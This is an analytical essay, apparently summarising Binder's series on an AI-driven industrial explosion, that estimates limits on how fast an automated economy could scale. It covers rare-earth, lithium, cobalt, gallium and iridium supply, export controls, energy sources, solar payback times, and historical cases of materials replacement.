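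Today, miners would lose money if they flooded the market with cerium. Binder suggests that an automated economy would mine as much ore as it needed for dysprosium, then stockpile or discard the other rare earths. This looks affordable. American mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in concentrate in 2025, worth $240 million, or $4.70 a kilogram. At that price, the 5 to 11 kilograms of oxides mined to get one robot's dysprosium would be worth $25 to $50. Separating them would cost extra, but the robot costs $30,000 in Binder's model.

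The price of dysprosium could rise a lot without making robots much more expensive. A robot contains about $26 of dysprosium at 2025 prices, and a tenfold price increase would add less than 1% to the robot's cost. Similarly, the IEA's minerals outlook estimates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

Pollution may be a tighter limit than money. Washing metals out of clay in the ground can contaminate groundwater with ammonia, and hard-rock ores often contain thorium and uranium, which end up in the waste.

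None of this requires a new design. It does require very fast digging, because an industry that keeps doubling runs through its reserves sooner than the usual "years of supply" suggest. If yearly use is now *u* and grows continuously at a rate *g*, then by the time it has grown by a factor *F*, industry will have used

(*u*/*g*) × (*F* − 1)

The table applies this to growth at 0.59 a year. For lithium and cobalt it uses the Survey's figures as Binder gives them.

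| Metal | Reserves (million tonnes) | Years of reserves at today's use | At ten times | At a hundred times | Used by the time demand has grown a hundredfold (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth oxides | over 85 | 220 | 22 | 2 | 65 |
| Lithium | 30 | 125 | 13 | 1.3 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 11 | 38 | 4 | 0.4 | 49 |

Rare-earth reserves would barely last until demand reached a hundred times today's, and would run out within months after that. Lithium reserves would run out a little earlier, though known lithium resources are about four times as large. Cobalt reserves would run out once demand reached about 23 times today's.

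### Weaker magnets, and motors with none

Manufacturers can also use less of the scarce elements, starting with dysprosium. Its share of the magnet varies widely and affects the calculation more than any other assumption. The IEA reports that dysprosium and similar heavy rare earths make up 8.5% to 11% of the magnets in high-performance electric cars. At 10%, a humanoid would need three times as much dysprosium as the table assumes. But magnets with little or no dysprosium keep most of their performance, and the IEA lists robotics among their uses. Some makers already sell them, while others are still at the pilot stage. These magnets tolerate less heat, so the motor may need better cooling. This is a small redesign, and a robot with cool-running joints might need hardly any other changes.

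Removing the neodymium is harder. Ferrite magnets, which are made from iron oxide and contain no rare earths, have been mass-produced for decades and are common in loudspeakers and small motors. But they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume. Matching the 3.6 kilograms of neodymium magnets in a humanoid would take about ten times the volume, or roughly 24 kilograms of ferrite. The average humanoid weighs about 60 kilograms, according to Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*, so the swap would make it a third heavier, and it would then need stronger motors to carry the load. Engineers would surely find a better solution than simply swapping the magnets, but it would require a new design.

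Other motors need no permanent magnets. Induction motors create their magnetic field with electric currents. They have run factory machinery for over a century, and Tesla's Model S originally used one. Induction motors need more copper, as Adamas Intelligence notes. They are also bulkier for the same torque and use more electricity. The IEA estimates that motors with rare-earth magnets save 20% to 40% of the energy that ordinary motors use. Going back to induction motors for pumps, conveyors and machine tools would clearly be copying a known design, and a heavier motor matters little in machines that stay in one place.

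A known design can also reduce the rare earths needed in wind turbines. Turbines whose blades turn the generator directly need very large magnets, but a geared turbine can use as little as a tenth as much rare-earth material, according to the manufacturer Vestas.

This leaves the joints of mobile robots, where the motor must be both small and strong. The most promising replacement is iron nitride, which in theory could match a good neodymium magnet. The American company Niron Magnetics has begun building a factory for it in Minnesota. But the IEA places the technology between the laboratory and pilot stages, and says its durability is unproven and it tends to lose nitrogen. S&P Global reports that the Japanese companies Proterial and Aichi Steel are also bringing magnets without rare earths to market. None of these yet replaces neodymium magnets in every demanding use.

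### Cobalt, gallium and iridium

Cobalt need not limit battery production, though it once looked like a serious obstacle. Manufacturers now mass-produce lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel. These batteries still need lithium, and they store less energy per kilogram, so a robot would run for a shorter time or carry a heavier pack. Industry could reserve cobalt for cutting tools and heat-resistant alloys, where it would remain useful.

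Gallium is used in power electronics, radio chips and LEDs, while the main processors in AI servers are made of silicon. Bauxite contains roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so the 450 million tonnes mined each year contain more than 20,000 tonnes of gallium. Refineries recover less than a twentieth of it, so *r* in the formula above is very low, and adding known recovery equipment to existing alumina plants could meet tenfold demand. Hundredfold demand would also require more bauxite, but an economy a hundred times as large would presumably mine far more of it for aluminium anyway. Many power chips can use silicon instead, with some loss of efficiency.

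Iridium is the scarcest of these metals. The world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes a year, as a by-product of platinum mining. One type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt of capacity, so the world's entire output would be enough for about 19 gigawatts a year. Building ten times that much would require platinum mining to grow tenfold too. Iridium would therefore run short very early, but manufacturers wouldn't need to invent a replacement. Alkaline electrolysers, an older type that companies already make in quantity, need no platinum-group metals.

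### Export controls

The shortages that motor and robot makers have experienced so far had political causes. In 2024 China produced 60% of the world's mined magnet rare earths, 91% of the refined metal and 94% of the strongest type of magnet. Geology doesn't explain China's share, since Brazil has reserves of 21 million tonnes, about half as much as China, but mined only 2,000 tonnes in 2025. The United States mined 51,000 tonnes from reserves less than a tenth the size of Brazil's.

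In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months. The IEA reports that some carmakers had to slow production or close plants temporarily. Mark (2026) recounts in *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets* that within weeks Elon Musk was telling investors about the effect on Tesla's production.

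Magnet makers responded by replacing some of the dysprosium and terbium with holmium or gadolinium. In October 2025 China announced licence requirements for holmium too, and for four other elements, processing equipment and foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended these rules a month later. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licence requirements from April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

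China has suspended its ban on exporting the chip materials gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still forbids sales for military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). From 29 December 2026, China will also require export licences for advanced legged robots and their joints, according to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026).

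Other countries could build their own refineries and magnet plants. The IEA estimates that this would take about $60 billion over ten years, a small sum for an industrial explosion. But these designs are known mainly to the Chinese firms that use them. Separating rare earths takes dozens to hundreds of chemical stages, few companies outside China make the equipment, and orders can take years to arrive. The IEA also lists gaps in practical knowledge, such as how to leach clays and make magnets to industrial specifications. Countries cut off from Chinese suppliers would have to work much of this out for themselves, as Mansfield's imitators did, though an automated economy in China would not.

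### Where a new design would be needed

| Element | When present supply becomes inadequate | Way out | Copying or redesign | In mass production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium | About 20 million humanoids a year | Mine more and discard the rest | Copying | Yes |
| | | Magnets with little or no dysprosium | Small redesign | Partly |
| Neodymium | About 70 million humanoids a year | More mines | Copying | Yes |
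| | | Ferrite or induction motors in fixed machines | Copying | Yes |
| | | New magnets for mobile robots | Invention | No |
| Cobalt | About 20 times today's demand | Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Copying | Yes |
| Gallium | Over ten times today's demand, if aluminium output stays the same | Recover more from bauxite | Copying | Yes |
| Iridium | About 19 gigawatts of electrolysers a year | Alkaline electrolysers | Copying | Yes |

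The first two thresholds are where humanoids alone would use all of today's output. Dysprosium would probably be the first element to change robot design, because magnet makers can cut their use of it faster than miners can open new clay deposits. Neodymium is the only one that might force a real invention, and only for machines that must be light and strong. Known neodymium reserves would be enough for ten billion humanoids but not for a hundred billion. By then, engineers would need either a better magnet or robots that did most of their work bolted to the floor.

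## Supplying ten or a hundred times as much energy

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. Energy use took 75 years to grow sixfold, and at Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year it would grow sixfold again in about three years.

A larger economy could use less energy for its size if it ran on electricity. Fossil fuels supply 86% of today's energy, but roughly two-thirds of their energy is lost as waste heat, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. If electric machines avoided all of this loss, today's economy would need only about 8 TW. The real saving would be smaller, because some equipment, such as cement kilns, needs the heat.

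| Size of the economy | Energy used as it is today | All-electric, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 19 TW | 8 TW |
| 10 times | 190 TW | 80 TW |
| 100 times | 1,900 TW | 800 TW |

### Oil, gas and coal

People have burned most of the oil they extracted, whereas copper stays in use. Binder therefore estimates how much of each fuel went into making today's machines and buildings rather than running them.

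| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Used to build today's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,570 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 38 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | about 10,000 | 130 |

Doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, since industry would also burn oil while it expanded. A fivefold economy would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than remains. By these figures, oil would run out when the economy was about two and a half to three times its present size. Binder's figure of a fourfold economy, given earlier, seems to count only the oil that goes into new capital. Some shale contains kerogen, a solid that companies can heat to make oil. In Binder's estimate, this oil might be barely enough to stretch the supply to a fivefold economy, but each barrel would need three to five times as much equipment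 as a barrel of oil does today.

Gas would last longer. A tenfold economy would need 675 trillion cubic metres, and Binder expects geology to become a serious limit at eight to ten times today's size. There is enough coal for a tenfold economy but not for a hundredfold one, though Binder thinks coal would not run short in an economy of any plausible size. If coal, like gas, required twice the amount that went into the capital itself, the recoverable coal would support an economy about forty times today's size.

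A commenter on Binder's series objected that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel commercially, and that industry uses less oil than other fuels to make capital goods. Binder replied that his limit applies only to present methods and that there are plenty of substitutes. So making up for a shortage of oil would require a great many new fuel plants, but not an invention.

The climate is a more serious problem. Energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, and each thousand billion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. If emissions grew with the economy at a rate of 0.59 a year, tenfold growth would release about 550 billion tonnes in under four years and add only about 0.25°C. But an economy that stayed at that size would emit about 360 billion tonnes a year, adding another degree roughly every six years. Growing a hundredfold on fossil fuels would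 release about 6,000 billion tonnes and add 2.7°C in less than eight years.

Fossil fuels could therefore power the first few doublings while industry built cleaner energy sources, but they could hardly sustain an economy ten times as large. The limit depends on how much climate damage people would accept, so owners who did not care about the climate could burn coal for longer.

### Nuclear power and waste heat

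Nuclear reactors supplied 8.8% of the world's electricity in 2025. Their output grew by only about 1.2% that year, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*.

Ordinary reactors use about 200 tonnes of natural uranium to supply a gigawatt for a year. Supplying 80 TW would take 16 million tonnes a year, roughly twice all the uranium in known deposits. Breeder reactors, which turn most of the uranium into usable fuel, could get about sixty times as much energy from it. The same deposits would then last about thirty years in a tenfold economy and three years in a hundredfold one. Russia runs two large breeders, so the design is known, but few engineers have experience with it.

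Reactors also take a long time to build. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, a think-tank report on electricity for data centres, allows five to ten years for new nuclear plants. An economy growing continuously at a rate of 0.59 a year would grow about 19-fold in five years. Binder excludes fission from his search for the fastest-growing energy system because of such delays. He still thinks reactors could in principle take days or weeks to generate as much energy as was used to build them.

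Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. An economy a hundred times larger that used energy as we do now would add almost 1,900 TW of heat. Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is 3.7 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly more than that, and climate scientists expect it to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run. An all-electric economy would add less, about 1.6 watts per square metre. But if its electricity came from reactors, which release about three units of heat for every unit of electricity, the total would be 4.7.

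Solar panels add heat to the planet only if they absorb more sunlight than the ground they cover. Desert sand might reflect a third of the light and a panel a tenth. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel would absorb about 47 watts more than the sand and produce about 40 watts of electricity. So panels on bright sand could add about as much heat as they supply in electricity, while panels on dark ground would add very little.

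A better power source would not remove this limit. Industry would need more efficient machines, reflective surfaces elsewhere to compensate, or sites away from the Earth.

### Solar power with today's equipment

Sunlight could power a much larger economy. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying 80 TW for an economy ten times larger would take 2 million square kilometres of panels, a little over 1% of the world's land. An economy a hundred times larger would need 20 million square kilometres, more than all the world's cropland. Gaps between rows of panels and losses in storage would increase both figures.

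The solar industry is still tiny by comparison. The world installed 664 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025 according to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), or 698 GW according to *Snapshot 2026* (de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues, 2026). These figures measure output in full sun, and average output is much lower. The IEA's figures show that solar generation rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, the largest annual increase ever for any source, excluding rebounds after economic shocks. That increase averages only 68 GW over the year. At this pace, reaching 80 TW would take more than a thousand years.

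It would take eight doublings of solar output. Installed capacity has tripled in the past four years, and at that rate eight doublings would take about twenty years. But growth in yearly installations has slowed, from 93% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, according to pv magazine. SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, the first fall in over twenty years, mainly because China has changed its policies. Crowded grids and periods of negative electricity prices also discourage buyers. These are problems of demand and planning, so they are weak evidence about how fast robots could install panels for owners who wanted all the power they could get.

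Two materials, one of which is silver, would limit solar power well before land did. Even in sunny places, supplying an average of 80 TW would require panels with about 500 TW of output in full sun. At the 10 milligrams per watt that manufacturers used in 2025, these panels would contain 5 million tonnes of silver, or about 145 years of the world's current supply. Exact copies of today's panels therefore could not power a tenfold economy. Almost the whole industry would have to switch from silver to copper, as some manufacturers have begun to do.

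The other is lithium for batteries. Companies added about 110 GW of battery storage in 2025, according to GreentechLead's *Global Energy Demand Growth Slows in 2025 as Solar PV Leads Surge*. An economy that used 80 TW through a twelve-hour night would need 960 terawatt-hours of storage, roughly 3,000 times what those batteries hold if they can run for three hours at full power. At about a tenth of a kilogram of lithium per kilowatt-hour, that much storage would take 96 million tonnes of lithium, which is three times the reserves and most of the known resources.

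There are other ways to deal with the lack of solar power at night. Pumping water uphill to store energy is old and reliable, but there are too few suitable valleys. Sodium batteries need no lithium and are in early commercial production. Factories could also run only by day, but their machines would then sit idle for more than half the time.

Grids would be less of a problem than they are now. *The Rise of AI* also allows five to ten years for building power lines to large solar and wind farms, but an automated economy could avoid many of those lines by building new factories next to the panels, since robots could work in a desert.

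### Energy payback time

Making solar panels takes energy, which limits how fast solar power can expand. A system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. Binder gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If all the energy from such panels went into making more of them, their number would grow by 10% a day and double every week.

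More generally, let *P* be the power that a group of panels produces and *T* their payback time. Adding one watt of capacity takes as much energy as one watt supplies over the time *T*. Even if all the power goes into expansion, capacity therefore grows at

d*P*/d*t* = *P*/*T*

so the growth rate cannot exceed 1/*T*. If only a share *f* of the power goes into building more power supply, the rate is *f*/*T*. The rest of the economy can outgrow its energy supply for a while by using energy more efficiently, but not if its methods stay the same.

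In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates such payback times for every industry from the same input-output tables. A steel industry's payback time, for example, is how long its plants take to produce the steel needed, directly or indirectly, to build plants of the same capacity. He compares an economy with today's energy supply to one in which electricity replaces fossil fuels and comes from large solar farms like today's.

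| Industry | Payback time with today's energy | Payback time with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Switching to solar power lowers the maximum growth rate of the whole economy from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, which raises the doubling time from about seven months to about 17 months. Electricity accounts for most of the slowdown. At a growth rate of 0.48, an energy system with a payback time of 1.57 years uses 75% of its output (0.48 × 1.57) to expand itself, leaving 25% for building everything else.

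Both growth rates assume emergency utilization and no spending on offices or other human needs. They appear to leave out construction delays. Under the one-industry equation given earlier, an average delay of three months would lower the growth rate of 0.48 to about 0.43.

### Published payback times and the cost of storage

Binder writes that present-day methods of producing energy have payback times of around one year. That fits solar power, but his table gives only a month for today's mostly fossil-fuelled power industry, and oil and gas wells take about 41 days. (A power station's payback time looks short partly because the wells and mines that supply its fuel belong to other industries.)

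The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, a German research body, has reported energy payback times of about a year for solar panels, depending on the type of panel and the sunlight. Binder's figure of 1.6 years is longer, perhaps because his method covers the whole supply chain, including the firms that make frames and cables.

Studies also differ in how they measure energy. Many count a unit of solar electricity as the roughly three units of fuel that an ordinary power station would burn to make it. This can make the payback time look up to three times shorter than counting the electricity itself would. Binder counts the electricity, which makes sense for an economy that has no fuel to save.

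Storage is the main reason to think that even Binder's longer figure is too optimistic. He describes the solar economy without mentioning batteries, although he found in the first part of the series that they slow growth substantially. That calculation allowed for four hours of storage, and Binder agreed with a commenter who objected that this was not nearly enough for a reliable supply.

By a rough calculation, storing enough energy to last a full night would lower the economy's growth rate from 0.48 to about 0.40. Making a lithium battery takes a few hundred times as much energy as the battery can hold, so suppose it takes 300 times as much. One watt of steady power needs 12 watt-hours of storage to last the night, and making that battery takes 3,600 watt-hours. One watt takes 150 days to supply that much energy, and the payback time grows by the same amount. With construction delays as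 well, the economy would take almost two years to double.

Even at that pace, a solar economy would grow tenfold in less than seven years.

### Panels built to last a year

Most of the mass of today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years of weather. Like other long-lived equipment, such panels would be wasteful in a fast-growing economy. Binder, with help from Claude, therefore designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible and lasts one year.

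The panel is a sheet of plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one infrared, an arrangement called a tandem cell. Binder expects the cell to turn about 25% of the sunlight into electricity.

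The design stores electricity for the night in iron-air batteries. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, which releases the energy when it rusts again in air. The battery returns only about 55% of the electricity, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium, but its main ingredient costs almost nothing.

If the panels are 1,000 kilometres from the factories that use the power, the payback time is about ten days:

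| Part of the system | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

Nearly all of the improvement over today's panels comes from using less material, since factories would still need about as much energy per kilogram as they do now. Even if they reached the thermodynamic minimum, the least energy that chemistry allows, the payback time would fall only to 3.4 days. After growth had ended, replacing the system every year would take about ten days of output, or only about 3% of the year's total.

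The factories that make the parts take energy to build too. Suppose a plant processes as much energy in *b* days as it took to build the plant. In an economy growing at a rate *g*, the average age of a plant is 1/*g*, so each plant has had little time to repay its own cost. This raises the energy cost of its products by a factor of 1 + *gb*. Adding up all the plants gives a payback time of *T*₀ + *gS*, where *T*₀ is the payback time without the factories, and *S* combines the energy each step uses with its value of *b*. At the fastest possible growth, *g* multiplied by the payback time equals 1, so

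*Sg*² + *T*₀*g* = 1

For the system in the table, *T*₀ is 10.4 days and *S* is 154 days squared. The solution is 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building the factories and supplying the parts raise this to 16 days. Binder made the same calculation for four versions:

| Version | Payback time without factories | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the factories, daytime only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
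| Next to the factories, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, daytime only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

When power has to travel long distances, batteries speed up growth by evening out the current. Losses rise with the square of the current, so a line that carries power only by day needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one that carries the same energy evenly day and night with the same losses.

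### How much of the new design is unproven

The power lines in this design are ordinary aluminium cables on steel towers, but other parts are far from mass production:

- **Tandem panels.** The best cells made from two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Nobody yet makes them at scale, and they would have to survive a year outdoors with only thin plastic and a coating to keep out moisture.
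- **The moisture coating.** Makers of flexible electronics apply it by a slow process. Binder assumes that factories could use faster ones.
- **The battery's catalyst.** Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. A simpler catalyst would lower the efficiency from 55% to about 50%.

Binder also used Claude to estimate the size and construction time of the 36 kinds of plant that would make the parts. Most would weigh between a sixth as much and the same as comparable plants today, and the delivery vehicles would weigh a nineteenth as much because they would run around the clock. These estimates would be weak evidence on their own, but he also repeated the calculation with the amount of capital that today's factories use, and the doubling time rose only from 13 days to 32.

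This check assumes that the claims about the panel and the battery are correct. If the panel took ten times as much energy to make as Binder thinks, the payback time would rise only from 10 days to about 27. The battery matters more. If the iron-air design failed, using lithium batteries instead would add about 150 days by the rough estimate above, and running industry only by day would be much faster.

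The new design has material limits of its own. The table gives the amounts needed, in millions of tonnes, and the power at which the system would use up the world's reserves.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Reserves | Reserves used up at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | about 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | about 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 | about 480 TW |
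| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | about 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | about 1,100 TW |

Binder rounds these to limits near 100 TW for caesium and iodine and near 1,000 TW for tin. Caesium and iodine would therefore run short once an all-electric economy had grown about tenfold. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it is expensive. Caesium is harder to find, but Binder thinks engineers could develop perovskite cells without it.

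He also writes that copper would not run short until panels covered most of the world's land and supplied about 6,000 TW. But known copper resources would be enough for only about 1,700 TW, so the rest would have to come from undiscovered deposits.

### Energy is only one limit on speed

The whole economy would not double in two weeks even if the power system could. In Binder's tables, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Machine tools, steelworks and similar industries would then limit growth.

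| Energy supply | Rest of industry | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's solar farms | Today's equipment | 0.48 | 17 months | 4.8 years |
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | Today's equipment | 1.15 | 7 months | 2 years |
| Free | Today's equipment | 1.5 | 5 to 6 months | 1.5 years |
| New solar design, 1,000 km away | No limit on growth | 20 | 13 days | 6 weeks |

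(None of these rates includes construction delays.)

Existing types of equipment could thus supply a much larger economy within years, if manufacturers replaced the silver in solar panels and found enough lithium-free storage. New designs for panels and batteries could shorten the doubling time from about a year and a half to about half a year. To double in weeks, industry would also need faster ways to make machine tools, vehicles, robots and chips. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about complex machines, because their long supply chains are much harder to analyse from basic physics than a plastic sheet or a power line.

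## How long new technology took when resources ran short

A large enough economy would need solar panels without silver, a way to use copper ore too poor for ordinary mills, and perhaps strong magnets without neodymium. Industry has run short of important materials before, and those cases give some idea of how long replacements take.

### Why scarcity attracts inventors

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation.

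Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, developed a model in which inventors also care how many customers they will have. If copper became scarce, its high price would make copper-saving machines more valuable. But factories would also be using more aluminium, so there would be more buyers for machines that work with aluminium. Which of these matters more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two metals. In a simple version of the model, the long-run result is

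technology for *A* / technology for *B* ∝ (*A*/*B*)^(σ − 1)

where *A* and *B* are the quantities of two inputs, and "technology" means how much industry gets out of each unit. Suppose the supply of *A* falls to a quarter of what it was, relative to *B*. If the inputs are hard to substitute, with σ at 0.5, technology for the scarce input doubles relative to the other. If they are easy to substitute, with σ at 2, technology for the abundant input improves fourfold relative to the scarce one. Either way, inventors relieve the shortage, but in the first case they stretch the scarce input and in the second they improve its substitute.

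Energy is one input that is hard to replace quickly. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) found that in the United States the elasticity of substitution (σ) between fossil energy and other inputs was close to zero from one year to the next. The paper's measure of energy-saving technology had hardly improved for decades, then improved rapidly when oil prices jumped in the 1970s. Other productivity growth slowed at the same time, which suggests that work on saving energy drew inventors away from other work.

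### Energy prices and patents

In a 2002 study, David Popp measured how strongly inventors respond. He counted American patent applications in 11 energy technologies as a share of all applications, so that general changes in patenting would not distort the result. He also accounted for how useful earlier patents were to later inventors, based on how often later patents cited them.

Popp (2003) found in *Lessons From Patents* that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually led to about 3.5% more energy patents. If that relationship held for very large increases, multiplying prices by ten would multiply the number of patents by only about 2.3 (10^0.354). The response was quick but not very strong. Inventors applied for 10 solar patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975. Across all 11 technologies, Popp's estimates imply that half of the eventual response came within four years and 85% within ten.

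Other researchers have found responses of a similar size. Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that a 10% rise in energy prices led to 3.4% more green inventions. *Environmental policy and innovation* (Popp, 2019) reviews two studies of cars. In one, a 10% rise in fuel prices led to 2.4% more American patents for fuel-saving technology, and in the other it led to almost 10% more patents worldwide for electric, hybrid and similar cars.

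Invention may slow before the shortage ends. Energy prices kept rising until 1981, but patents in most of the technologies Popp studied peaked in the late 1970s. He attributes this to diminishing returns, as each improvement made the next one harder to find. Having specialists already at work also helps. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found in *Induced innovation, inventors and the energy transition* that when natural gas prices rose, most of the extra clean-energy patents came from people who had already been inventing in that field.

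Patents are only a rough guide to what industry can use, since most have little commercial value. In another study, Popp estimated how energy consumption responded to prices in 13 energy-intensive American industries. Invention accounted for about a third of the change. The rest came from switching to other inputs with the technology firms already had. This supports the view that industry would mostly use known designs, at least for price changes like those of the 1970s.

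### The cotton famine

The American Civil War cut British mills off from most of their raw material. In 1860 the United States supplied 77% of Britain's cotton and India 17%. After the war began in 1861, the North blockaded Southern ports, and British textile output fell by as much as half. India was the only other large supplier, but its cotton was dirtier and its seeds were harder to remove.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used British patents from 1855 to 1876 to see how inventors reacted. He compared 19 kinds of textile machinery with three others that were especially important for Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds, and certain machines for opening and cleaning the fibres. Before the war, these three accounted for 4% to 6% of the patents. Their share peaked above 15% in 1863 and was back to 6% by 1867. In his main estimate, patents for these machines roughly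 tripled relative to the others.

This is unusually good evidence that scarcity caused the inventions, because the shortage came from a distant war whose scale surprised people. The size of the effect is uncertain because only three kinds of machine were affected, but the effect was still statistically significant under a very conservative test.

Patents for removing dirt during carding, which combs the fibres, rose first because mills could often fit the improvements to machines they already had. Dobson & Barlow, a leading machine maker, received wartime orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Cotton gins took longer because inventors often had to design a whole new machine, and gin patents did not peak until 1863–64. Dobson & Barlow had made no gins before the war but went through four designs in four years.

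Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% in 1866–68. The new machines were an improvement, but much of the benefit came after the American Civil War ended.

Inventors concentrated on the substitute available in large quantities. Indian cotton became much more abundant relative to American cotton, yet its relative price recovered as the new machines spread. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became relatively more abundant, but their relative prices stayed low. Observers at the time thought these countries supplied too little cotton to justify new machinery. An automated economy would probably also put far more effort into aluminium or ferrite than into materials that could never meet more than a small part of demand.

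### From shortage to volume production

Some well-known replacements took two years and others fifteen. The dates of the shortages are approximate, because a shortage often develops gradually.

| Replacement | Shortage or warning | Worked in a laboratory or trial | Volume production | Years from shortage to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ammonia | 1898 | 1909 | 1913 | 15 |
| Open-pit mining of poor copper ore | About 1900 | 1904 | 1906 | About 6 |
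| Froth flotation of copper ore | About 1900 | 1905 | 1915 | About 15 |
| Synthetic rubber in the United States | 1942 | 1929 | 1944 | 2 |
| Iron pellets from taconite | Early 1940s | 1910s to 1940s | 1955 | About 13 |
| Magnets with less dysprosium | 2010 | By 2005 | 2012 | 2 |
| Cheaper way to make titanium | 1948 | Several since the 1950s | None yet | Over 75 |

**Ammonia.** In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in air, because the nitrate deposits in Chile would not last. In 1909 Fritz Haber made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen in a small apparatus. Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF then had to scale up the process for a factory. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, but the world's stock was only about 100 kilograms, so Bosch's colleagues tested thousands of alternatives and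 found one based on iron. Bosch's first steel reactors burst after about 80 hours because hydrogen attacked the steel, so he lined them with soft iron. The factory opened in 1913, four years after Haber's demonstration.

**Copper.** Around 1900, electrification was raising demand for copper while the richest ores were running down. At Bingham Canyon in Utah, engineers proposed mining ore of about 2% copper from a huge open pit. They started digging in 1906 with steam shovels, which iron mines and railway builders already had. Froth flotation took longer. Inventors had been patenting ways to separate minerals with oil since 1860, but the process became practical only when engineers used it on zinc ore at Broken Hill in Australia. Large copper mills adopted it about ten years later.

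**Rubber.** Early in 1942, Japan occupied the countries that supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. German chemists had developed a good synthetic rubber in 1929, and German factories were already making it in quantity. American production of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 1941 to over 700,000 in 1944. The US government had begun preparing in 1940, and Denain and Rivière count four years for building the industry from almost nothing. By the definition used here, synthetic rubber was already a known design when the shortage came, so one of the fastest cases in the table is an example of copying.

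**Taconite** is a hard rock from Minnesota that contains roughly 25% to 30% iron. To use it, a plant must grind it to powder, pull out the iron mineral with magnets and bake the result into pellets that a blast furnace can take. Edward Davis of the University of Minnesota began working on it in the 1910s. A company opened a plant in 1922 but closed it two years later because richer ore was still cheap. Interest returned when the Second World War used up much of that ore, and the first large pellet plant opened in 1955. Prices and taxes, rather than science, caused much of the delay.

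**Dysprosium.** In 2010 China reduced its export quotas for rare earths, and by mid-2011 the price of dysprosium had risen more than tenfold. Magnet makers had usually mixed dysprosium through the whole magnet. Japanese researchers had already shown that it was possible to coat the magnet's surface instead and heat it, so that the dysprosium spread along the boundaries between crystal grains, where it is most useful. In 2012 Nissan introduced a motor for its Leaf electric car that used 40% less dysprosium. Honda and Daido Steel did not start producing a hybrid-car motor without dysprosium or terbium until 2016.

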